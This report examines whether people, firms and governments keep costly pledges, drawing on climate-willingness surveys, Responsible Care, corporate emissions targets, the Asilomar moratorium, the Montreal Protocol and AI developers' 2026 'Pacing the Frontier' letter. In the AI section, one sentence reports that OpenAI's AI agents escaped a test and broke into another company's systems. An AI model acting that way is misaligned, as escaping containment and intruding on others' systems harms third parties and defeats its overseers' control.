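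People who work on environmental policy guess others' willingness no better than the public does. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, surveyed 191 people at the assembly's 2024 meeting. On average, respondents guessed that 37% of the world's population would say they were willing to give 1% of their salary to help fix climate change. Respondents included politicians, staff of the United Nations and other international bodies, and at least 24 active negotiators (Oxford Martin School, *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds*, 2025). Ettinger hopes the finding will encourage officials to pursue more ambitious policies, since they may have more public support than they realise.

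The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The delegates misjudged what people tell an interviewer, but an official considering a carbon tax needs to know how people will vote and whether they will pay. In Washington State, a delegate who expected less support than the surveys showed would have been right.

### What happens when people learn the true figures

The case for correcting these guesses is that low ones can reinforce themselves. In their review of research on climate inaction, Fallucchi and colleagues distinguish beliefs about what others do from beliefs about what others expect. Accurate beliefs of both kinds can sustain cooperation among people who want to do their share, but when people underestimate both, they do less than they otherwise would, which gives everyone else more reason to think that nobody cares.

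In the global survey, people who guessed that more others were willing were also more willing themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each additional point in their guess. If the guesses caused the willingness, correcting a 26-point error would raise the share who say yes by about 12 points, to 81%. But as with the Zurich students, people's own willingness may partly shape their guesses, so only an experiment can show whether correcting those guesses has any effect.

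In March 2021, Andre and colleagues asked 2,000 adults in the United States whether they tried to fight global warming, and whether people in the country should. Of these, 62% said they did and 79% said people should, but on average respondents guessed that the figures were 51% and 61%. They could earn $1 if their answer to a randomly chosen question was within three points of the truth, so they had a reason to guess carefully. In April the researchers surveyed another 6,000 people and randomly divided them into three groups. One group learned that 62% of Americans tried to fight global warming, another learned that 79% thought people should, and a control group learned neither.

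Everyone then used a slider to divide $450 between themselves and atmosfair, a charity that offsets carbon emissions by financing renewable energy. The sum was about the cost of offsetting a typical American's emissions for a year. The researchers carried out the choices of only 25 participants, picked at random. If they picked the 25 from all 8,000 people in the two surveys, each choice had about a 1 in 320 chance of taking effect, so giving away half of the $450 cost a participant 70 cents on average.

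The 62% message raised the average donation by $12, or 4.7%, and the 79% message by $16, or 6.3%. Neither increase is likely to be due to chance. The increases were larger among people who had guessed too low, at $15 and $19, as one would expect if the messages worked by correcting beliefs. Some of the largest effects were among climate sceptics. Those who did not think humans cause climate change gave $39 more after learning how many Americans tried to fight it. Both messages also slightly increased support for climate policies, but neither clearly made people more willing to protest, volunteer or contact officials.

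Participants may have given more because they sensed what the researchers wanted. Andre and colleagues tried to prevent this by presenting the true figure as feedback on the guess. The messages still increased giving by more than the misperceptions would predict. Among people who had received no message, those who guessed 10 points higher gave about $6 more. The average participant guessed 10 points too low on the first figure and 17 points too low on the second, so correcting those errors should have added roughly $6 and $11. The messages may have worked partly as reminders or hints, but chance could also explain why the effects were larger than predicted.

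The donations also don't show how much people would give up from their own pockets. In the first survey they averaged $225. Since people who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more than those who said they would not, the unwilling group must still have given at least $157 on average. It is much easier for people to give away $157 of a windfall they will almost certainly never receive than to give up part of their pay every month. Andre and colleagues acknowledge that the windfall may have raised donations, and say they were mainly interested in differences between groups.

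### A message about carbon taxes

A similar experiment on a specific policy had a different result. For *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026) recruited 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans in March 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants guessed what share of registered voters supported making fossil fuel companies pay a carbon tax and using the revenue to reduce other taxes. The average guess was 61% and the true figure was 66%, a smaller error than in the earlier experiment. About half the participants then learned the true figure.

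Each participant then divided $10 between themselves and the Citizens' Climate Lobby, which campaigns for a carbon tax. Participants earned about $1.30 on average, including a $1.20 fee, which suggests that the researchers paid out few of these decisions.

People who saw the message corrected about 87% of their initial error, but they did not give more. Their average donation was $1.97, compared with $2.19 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The message made no clear difference to donations among people who had guessed too low, but it lowered the average from $2.69 to $2.09 among those who had guessed correctly or too high. Galdikiene and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to keep more money than to give more away, and that those who learn that support is weaker than they thought may not want to pay for everyone else. The message had no effect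 on participants' own stated support for climate policies.

The message may have made people more willing to talk. The researchers asked participants for the lowest payment they would accept to join a five-minute video call about climate policy with a member of their own party. People who had seen the message asked for $13.15 on average, compared with $14.20 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and donations, and it came from the Republicans. After the experiment, the researchers invited two people who had agreed to take part for $5 or less, and both confirmed but didn't join the call.

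### Why the experiments disagree

Kevin Tiede and his colleagues also found no obvious effect on donations when they told people how many others were willing to give to WWF. So only one of the three sets of experiments found an increase.

Galdikiene and colleagues think the subject of the message matters, because "fighting global warming" is an attractive idea that costs nothing in the abstract, while a carbon tax may remind people of what they would have to pay. The direction of people's errors matters too. Only 56% of their participants had underestimated support, so the message gave many of the others a reason to do less. In the earlier American study, 67% had underestimated how many people tried to fight global warming, and 76% had underestimated how many thought they should.

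The experiments also differ in how small an effect they could detect. In the earlier experiment, the increases of $12 and $16 were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the researchers needed groups of about 2,000 people to detect them. The carbon tax experiment had about 800 people in each group, and each WWF group probably had fewer than half as many. Among those who had guessed too low about the carbon tax, the result is compatible with anything from a 16% fall in donations to a 20% rise, so it does not rule out an increase of 5% or 6%. The 60-cent fall among the other participants is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which people who had guessed too high gave no less after learning the truth.

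The studies also differed in how hard it was to give. In the first American survey, where people divided a $450 windfall, 94% gave something. In the carbon tax experiment, 62% of the control group gave part of the $10. In the WWF survey, which asked for 1% of household income, 4% gave. The only positive result comes from the research in which giving was easiest. This fits the idea that attitudes affect behaviour mainly when acting on them is easy, but it may be a coincidence, because there are so few experiments and they differ in many other ways.

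Other attempts to correct beliefs about public opinion have had little effect on people's own views and actions. *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* reports an experiment that surveyed Germans twice. Learning about public opinion changed what they believed about others for some time, but changed their own views only slightly and briefly. A study in 11 countries also told people how widespread belief in climate change was, a strategy that the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* describes as "not very effective".

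### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Campaigns to correct these misjudgments are usually based on the assumption that people underestimate others' willingness for social reasons, such as news coverage of a loud minority or the silence of a majority. According to the University of Erfurt, part of the error may instead come from people's tendency to guess middling values, which Tiede and his colleagues found in their surveys.

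The average guess about others' support can be wrong even if people have no bias for or against others, because a guess about a very large or very small share has more room to be wrong on one side. Suppose that 90% of a town supports a new park, and that residents' guesses are off by 30 points, half of them too low and half too high. Those who guess low say 60%, but those who guess high can't go above 100%, so the average guess is 80%. If only 10% supported the park, the same kind of error would produce guesses of 0% and 40%, which average 20%. A researcher would find a perception gap of 10 points in either case.

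Uncertainty may pull people's guesses towards 50%, which could explain some of the gap in the global survey, but probably not all of it. If this were the only cause, the average guess should have been between 50% and the true share of 69%, but the public guessed 43% and the UN delegates 37%. In 11 of the 125 countries, no more than half the population said they were willing to contribute, so a pull towards 50% should have made the guesses there accurate or too high, but they were also too low.

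The statistical explanation works better if guesses drift towards a lower figure. The formula that fitted the WWF answers has a starting guess of 32.5%. For a true share of 69%, it predicts an average guess of about 45%, close to the 43% in the global survey. But this doesn't explain why people who know little assume that only a third of others are willing. They may be pessimistic about other people, and the statistical explanation was supposed to work without assuming that.

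Guesses about money were also pessimistic. In November 2022, Andre and colleagues asked a new group to estimate how much of the $450 that people in their first survey had donated, again rewarding accuracy. The true average was $225, exactly half, so a tendency to guess near the middle should have caused no error. The average guess was $128, and 86% of people guessed below $225. The guessers may have imagined people dividing money they actually had, rather than a sum they would probably never receive. If so, they misjudged this survey but not necessarily how generous people are.

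### Predicting one's own generosity

What people say they would do is also a prediction, so the 69%, which has been treated as correct so far, could be wrong as well as the 43%. In studies published in 2000, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked people to predict their own generosity and other people's, then compared the predictions with what people did.

Before a charity daffodil sale at Cornell University, researchers asked students whether they would buy at least one flower and what share of their fellow students would. In another study, people predicted how much of a $5 payment they and others would give to charity. The table shows these results alongside those of the two climate surveys.

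| | What people said they would do | What they guessed others would do | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Give from a $5 payment | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |
| Give 1% of income to WWF | 37% | 23% | 4% |
| Give 1% of income, 125 countries | 69% | 43% | Not measured |

In Epley and Dunning's study, students overestimated how likely their classmates were to buy a flower by 13 points, and how likely they themselves were by 40. They had rated their classmates 27 points less likely to buy one than themselves, almost the same gap as in the global survey. Without the sales results, Epley and Dunning might have concluded from that gap that students needed to hear how generous their classmates were.

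In both studies, people overestimated how willing others were, but only by about a third as much as they overestimated their own willingness. In the WWF survey, people's guesses about others were again closer to the truth than their statements about themselves, though still far too high. Nobody in the global survey had to pay, so it cannot show whether people underestimated others or overestimated themselves.

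Some students may have forgotten the daffodil sale or been busy that day, so the result may partly reflect an ordinary failure to act on an intention. That explanation is less likely for the $5 payments. The sums were small, though, and the daffodil buyers were students at one American university, so the size of the error may differ for a tax or a monthly contribution.

Epley and Dunning also looked for the cause. People who learned how others had behaved used that information to predict what other people would do, but largely ignored it when predicting their own behavior. A student might know that few people buy charity flowers and still think she is kinder than most. If many people reason this way, their predictions can't all be right. For example, each of a town's 100 residents might expect half the town to pay into a fund and believe that he or she is in the more generous half. All 100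 would then say they would pay, but only 50 would do so if they are right about the town.

Such people are honestly mistaken, whereas someone who says yes to please an interviewer may know that he will not pay. An anonymous questionnaire gives people less reason to pretend, but doesn't correct a mistaken belief about oneself. Rewarding accurate predictions would also distinguish the two groups. People who were pretending would admit that they didn't expect to pay, while those who were sincerely mistaken would predict that they would, and lose the reward.

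Some survey respondents probably overestimate their own generosity sincerely, and others probably exaggerate it to look good, but it is hard to tell how often each happens. The higher willingness among Germans interviewed by telephone may reflect a wish to please the interviewer, but in the United States, telephone and online surveys found very similar shares of people willing to contribute. The difference matters when designing a commitment, because people who sincerely overestimate their generosity may agree in advance to a binding payment they expect to make anyway, while people who only want to look good will try to avoid signing.

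Because people tend to overrate themselves, asking them what others would pay can also give a better forecast than asking what they would pay themselves. The method is less useful for rare and costly acts such as giving to WWF, where people's guesses about others were also far too high.

### The evidence from behaviour

The claim that people overestimate their own generosity has the most direct behavioural support, because researchers compared people's predictions with the flowers they bought and the money they gave. People's guesses drift towards the middle, which helps explain why they misjudge others, including what others actually give, but does not by itself show that anyone would act differently with better information. The theory that people hold back because they underestimate others implies that better information would change what they do, but the behavioural evidence for it is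 one increase of about 5% in donations from a windfall that few participants would ever receive.

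## Do firms and governments keep the pledges they make together?

Several people in a company or government share the decision to make a pledge, and their successors may not feel bound by it. If a company gives up a profitable product, competitors may sell it instead. An organisation can also gain from a pledge before acting on it, if customers and regulators think better of it for signing.

A company may therefore find it worthwhile to make a pledge it doesn't intend to keep. Concern for its reputation may also lead it to keep a pledge, but only if somebody notices when it doesn't.

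### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so every company's reputation depended partly on how its competitors behaved. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices.

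The codes set out what companies should do but not how much pollution they should cut. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste, but King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check this. The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking an agreement.

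King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Chemicals differ greatly in toxicity, so King and Lenox weighted 246 of them according to the size of spill that requires emergency action. A one-pound spill of arsenic meets that threshold, as does a 5,000-pound spill of isopropyl alcohol, so they treated the two amounts as equal. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry. A company counted as dirtier than similar companies if its plants emitted more than predicted.

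Companies that were dirtier, larger, better known or more focused on chemicals were more likely to be members. Relative to similar plants, members reduced their emissions slightly more slowly than non-members after the programme began, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. In absolute terms, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, but by only about 2 points among members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the total could have credited the programme with an improvement that came mostly from elsewhere.

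King and Lenox are more confident that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed it. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, chance could explain why members made slower progress than non-members, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, making them look dirtier, or public pressure may have shifted to companies outside the programme.

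A code without sanctions can attract weak performers because they have the most to gain from looking like everyone else. A dirty company is more likely to face a lawsuit or an inspection, and after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Before the code, outsiders could learn something from how each company responded to criticism, but afterwards every member could point to the same rules. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the people or firms its organizers least want, and moral hazard when members make less effort because the scheme protects them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding to these problems, since the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

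Weak performers may also join because they have the most to learn. But if members had learned much from the programme, they should have improved faster than non-members.

King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American reactors. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The threat of government action probably made the institute's standards harder to ignore. But the institute also had fewer members, and they competed less with one another, so the comparison doesn't establish that sanctions explain the different results.

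The chemical industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

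### Emissions targets for 2020

A numerical target with a deadline is easier to check than a promise of "ongoing reduction". *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, with an average target of about 24%. Each company set its own target, so the pledges were unconditional, although any benefit to the climate depended on many companies keeping them.

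| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

Leaving out the 320 companies that stopped reporting on their targets gives a success rate of 88%, while counting them all as failures gives 61%. Jiang and colleagues could use other data to calculate the results for those of the 320 that had promised to reduce total emissions, and 63% of these would have missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320, about 72% of the 1,041 companies cut their emissions as much as they had promised. Any score for keeping promises, including those that outsiders give AI companies, depends on a similar choice about how to count missing results.

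Some of the companies that stopped mentioning their targets had replaced them with more ambitious ones for later years. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, whose financial statements for 2020 didn't mention its target for that year. The airline had set new goals to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. The pandemic can't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

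Even at a success rate of 61%, companies met their targets far more often than people who said they would give to WWF gave. But companies choose their own targets and may choose ones they expect to meet anyway. They also reported their own results, although Jiang and colleagues found that companies that reported failure had cut their emissions less. Companies with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others in the same database, so their success doesn't show that setting a target caused the cuts.

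Companies seem to have faced few consequences for missing a target. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of these acknowledged the failure. Journalists covered three of the failures. The researchers found no clear effect on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of news coverage. Ratings and the tone of coverage had improved when companies first announced their targets, so companies could gain a better reputation by setting a target and keep that benefit after missing the target.

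The three companies that journalists covered, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted missing their targets. Kraft Heinz shares did about 6% worse than expected around the time of the articles, and FedEx shares did about 4% worse. Two share prices are weak evidence, but if admitting failure does lower a company's share price, companies have a reason not to disclose missed targets.

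Disclosure laws may not stop companies from going silent about their targets. In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, 57% of companies met their targets and 34% went silent, compared with 71% and 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it, or that companies in countries without such laws may report success less accurately. A law that covered the targets themselves would make it harder for companies to drop one unnoticed.

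### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Governments have a similar problem with the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own climate pledge and the others review its progress. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether such reviews make people contribute more.

In one experiment, 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played a game in groups of five. Each student received 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute each chip. Every chip contributed, whatever its colour, paid each member of the group 5 cents. The group also faced a "catastrophe" that would cost each member €20, which was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the risk by two percentage points, so only a group that contributed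 every chip was safe.

Once a group had contributed more than 50 chips, another red chip was worth 45 cents to each member, with 5 cents from the payment and 40 cents from the lower risk of losing €20. The group gained €2.25 in total, but the student who gave up the €1 chip was 55 cents worse off. Students finished with €24 each if everyone gave everything and €14.50 each if nobody gave anything.

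Each student first proposed a target for the group, and the middle proposal became the target. Students then pledged how many chips they would give and contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, but everyone could see what the others had pledged and given. In three versions of the game, students also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

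In every version, including one without grades, the students pledged less than their target required and then gave less than they had pledged. Review after the pledges or at the end raised the average proposed target from 79 chips without review to about 92. Pledges also rose, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Contributions changed much less, and review after the pledges or between the rounds had no clear effect on them. Groups that knew they would be graded at the end gave 19% more than groups without review, reducing the average risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. That improvement would be valuable if real, but each version had only about ten groups, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time.

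The pledges did help distinguish groups that cooperated from groups that didn't. In the table below, a free rider is a student who gave five or fewer chips in the first round.

| Chips the group contributed | Number of groups | Average chips pledged | Average number of free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 91.4 | 0.09 |
| 51 to 74 | 22 | 84.6 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 74.5 | 1.66 |

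Groups that pledged more tended to give more, but pledges were a poor guide to how much a group would give. The least successful groups pledged an average of 74.5 chips and gave no more than 50. Students who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. One or two free riders could ruin a group's chances, because conditional cooperators gave less in the second round after seeing how little others had given in the first.

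The grades followed a pattern much like the reputations of companies with climate targets. Before anyone had contributed, students who pledged more got better grades. At the end, a student who pledged more got a worse grade than one who gave the same amount but pledged less. The students could punish broken promises because they saw every contribution, but few people noticed when companies missed their targets.

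The game may make review look more effective than it would be between countries. Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries express their pledges in different terms, which makes them hard to compare, and that free riding generally becomes more tempting in larger groups. But governments may care more about their reputations than anonymous students do. In another laboratory test, pledge and review did increase cooperation, possibly because conditional cooperators could learn how cooperative their partners were without risk.

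### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist warned that the bacteria might spread cancer, and in 1971 she gave up the experiment. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that in 1973 her fellow student John Morrow worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone frog DNA in bacteria. Their success increased other scientists' concern about the hazards and helped prompt the moratorium. Mertz had held back alone, and Cohen and Boyer later secured the patents on the basic technique.

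In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

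Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) says the recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed", even though many scientists had objected to it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words. But Berg led the effort, and the moratorium relied on scientists' word rather than inspections, so the claim probably means that nobody learned of a violation.

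Scientists had several reasons to comply with the pause. It was short and covered only some experiments, and nobody expected to fall behind if competitors waited too. The field was also small enough for word to spread quickly. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how researchers at meetings in Belgium and the United States heard the letter's recommendations before it was published. A laboratory that ignored the pause would probably have revealed this as soon as it published its results. Berg adds that scientists wanted their research to continue and preferred not to leave the rules to others.

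The moratorium did not stop the scientists from pursuing commercial advantage. Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter, and in November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on their behalf. The moratorium covered only experiments, so the application did not break it. In 1977, however, when researchers were racing to produce insulin commercially, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, violated the government guidelines that followed Asilomar. They were trying to clone the insulin gene and used bacterial DNA that the government had not yet certified as safe for this purpose. Yi reports that they kept working with the resulting clones after discovering the breach, although they eventually destroyed them. Berg doubts a similar conference would succeed in today's disputes, which often involve economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreements.

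### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is an agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Unlike the moratorium, it involved many countries and required lasting changes in industry. The OECD explains that an emission does the same damage wherever it occurs, so countries could have left the cost of protecting the ozone layer to others. Yet 163 countries had ratified the treaty by the time of the OECD's report, and almost all CFC production has since stopped.

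Governments adopted *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Under its terms, it could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. This is a participation threshold, a minimum level of support below which nobody has to act. Because the threshold counted consumption as well as countries, many small users could not bring the treaty into force without the large ones.

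In the dark street example, each £100 contribution gives every household £2 worth of light, so households that pay come out ahead only if more than 50 do. Suppose that households sign a pledge that takes effect once it reaches a threshold of 60 signatures. The table shows how much one household gains by signing or not signing. In the last column, paying households refuse to lend tools or do favours for non-paying ones, which costs each non-paying household £2 for every household that pays.

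| Other households that sign | It signs | It doesn't sign | It doesn't sign and loses favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 59 | £20 | £0 | £0 |
| 60 | £22 | £120 | £0 |
| 99 | £100 | £198 | £0 |

The threshold makes signing safe, because no household has to pay unless enough others do. If 59 others have signed, a household should sign, since its signature brings the pledge into effect. But if 60 others have already signed, a household gains more by staying out. A threshold can therefore produce a scheme with 60 payers and 40 free riders, and households may delay signing in the hope of being among the 40.

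Losing favours removes the reason to stay out only if enough households pay. If 40 pay, a household that stays out loses £80 in favours but saves £98 by not contributing. If 60 pay, it loses £120 and should join. The threshold and the penalty work well together because the threshold ensures that the penalty is large enough when the scheme begins.

The Montreal Protocol combined a threshold with limits on trade. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, this was meant to stop producers from moving their factories to those countries. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) argues that such measures encourage countries to ratify and discourage free riding. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a club of countries that want to act on climate change can't prevent outsiders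 from benefiting from its emission cuts, so it needs to offer or withhold something else, such as access to trade.

Negotiators also made joining more affordable. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* reports that they worried about whether developing countries could afford to comply. When governments agreed in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, developing countries received more time, along with money and technical help. A standing committee reviewed cases of non-compliance and reported publicly after each meeting. Chemical companies were also able to develop substitutes, so the treaty probably cost less to keep than a ban on something irreplaceable would have.

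### Experiments and single cases

The two successful cases had little in common.

| Feature | Moratorium | Montreal Protocol | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Yes, a small field | No | One case |
| Short term | Yes, about seven months | No | One case |
| Visible compliance | Informal, through publications | Reports and a review committee | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Trade measures | No | Yes | One case |
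| Participation threshold | No | Yes | One case |

Making compliance visible has the most direct experimental support, but it is not enough by itself. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could see everything the others gave, and most groups still failed to make a catastrophe unlikely. Punishment has broader support, since Fischbacher and Gächter also list it among the ways to sustain cooperation in public goods games. However, a fine in a laboratory differs from a trade restriction between countries.

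Scientists may have observed the 1974 moratorium because few of them were involved and it was short, but they also gave up little, and we can't test whether they would have observed it with larger profits at stake. The Montreal Protocol combined trade limits, a threshold, financial help and affordable substitutes. The arithmetic in the street example explains why the threshold and the trade limits might have worked well together, but we can't tell from the treaty's history whether either would have been enough without the money or the substitutes.

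## What costs have AI developers and leaders said they would bear?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, would give up far more by slowing down than biologists did in their 1974 moratorium, because they could immediately lose customers to a rival. Many leaders of these companies nonetheless said in 2026 that AI development might have to slow down. Most of them backed rules for the whole industry or made offers that depended on what their competitors did, and they offered to give up less on their own.

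### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether companies trying to build human-level AI should adopt 50 safety practices. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every practice. For some, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit them, 98% agreed. But the researchers didn't ask what the experts themselves would give up, and an academic could endorse all 50 practices without giving anything up.

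A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), mainly offers evidence about worries. It compared the attitudes of more than 4,000 AI researchers with the public's. Only 3% of the researchers prioritized existential risks when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. In a 2023 survey, 73% of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI-enabled biological weapons. These results are compatible, since people can worry a great deal about something that isn't their greatest worry. Neither result shows how much income or progress a researcher would sacrifice to reduce the danger.

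People who work at the frontier developers are best placed to answer that question. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, recommends asking them whether they would stop work if enough colleagues did, and what would prevent them from stopping. It describes earlier surveys of researchers as surveys of belief.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

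Employees of rival AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the text. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They thought society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of AI progress.

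akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison gives a later total of 1,324. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic endorsed the letter, as did OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. At those two companies, at least, employees who signed were not defying their employer.

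The table shows early estimates that thezvi quotes, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some signatories work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. These shares also don't measure how many employees agreed with the letter. Those who didn't sign may have opposed it, not seen it, or been reluctant to take a public position.

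Signing the text committed people to very little. It names no delay that the signatories or their employers would accept, and no money or product that they would give up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that it contains no request for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they didn't want a pause.

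The signatories' comments show widely differing views that a signature alone would not reveal. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather people planned it than improvised it in a crisis. Luke Bennett of Anthropic wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", so he apparently didn't regard a joint slowdown as a sacrifice.

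### Objections and replies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, thought the letter was too mild. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents to a reader and human extinction to a signatory. Thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it, because it let people support preparations for a slowdown whether or not they thought one was necessary yet. The ambiguity probably attracted more signatures, but it also made each one less informative.

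Several signatories said that people who run AI companies were asking the government to act because no company could do this by itself. Vie McCoy of OpenAI called it "something that is not possible for the labs to do on their own", and experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. Like the hockey players who wanted a helmet rule, the signatories could sincerely want a restriction without being willing to adopt it first.

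This reply holds for a slowdown itself but not for every step that would make one possible. A company can pay for research on how to verify a pause, or admit outside inspectors, without waiting for its competitors. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter but added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

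Other critics suspect commercial motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an essay Amodei published in September, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Amodei had already replied to similar accusations in his essay, writing that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators, and had tried to put "prudence over profit".

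An offer can be sincere even if it serves the company's interests. If a joint slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead, the company has a reason to keep its word, just as chemical companies with substitutes to sell had less reason to resist a ban on CFCs. That self-interest is also a reason to look closely at the terms, since a leader may prefer limits that mainly hold back the companies behind it.

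### Offers to slow down

Anthropic made the clearest offer in June, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. It wrote that if there were systems to verify what other companies were doing, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

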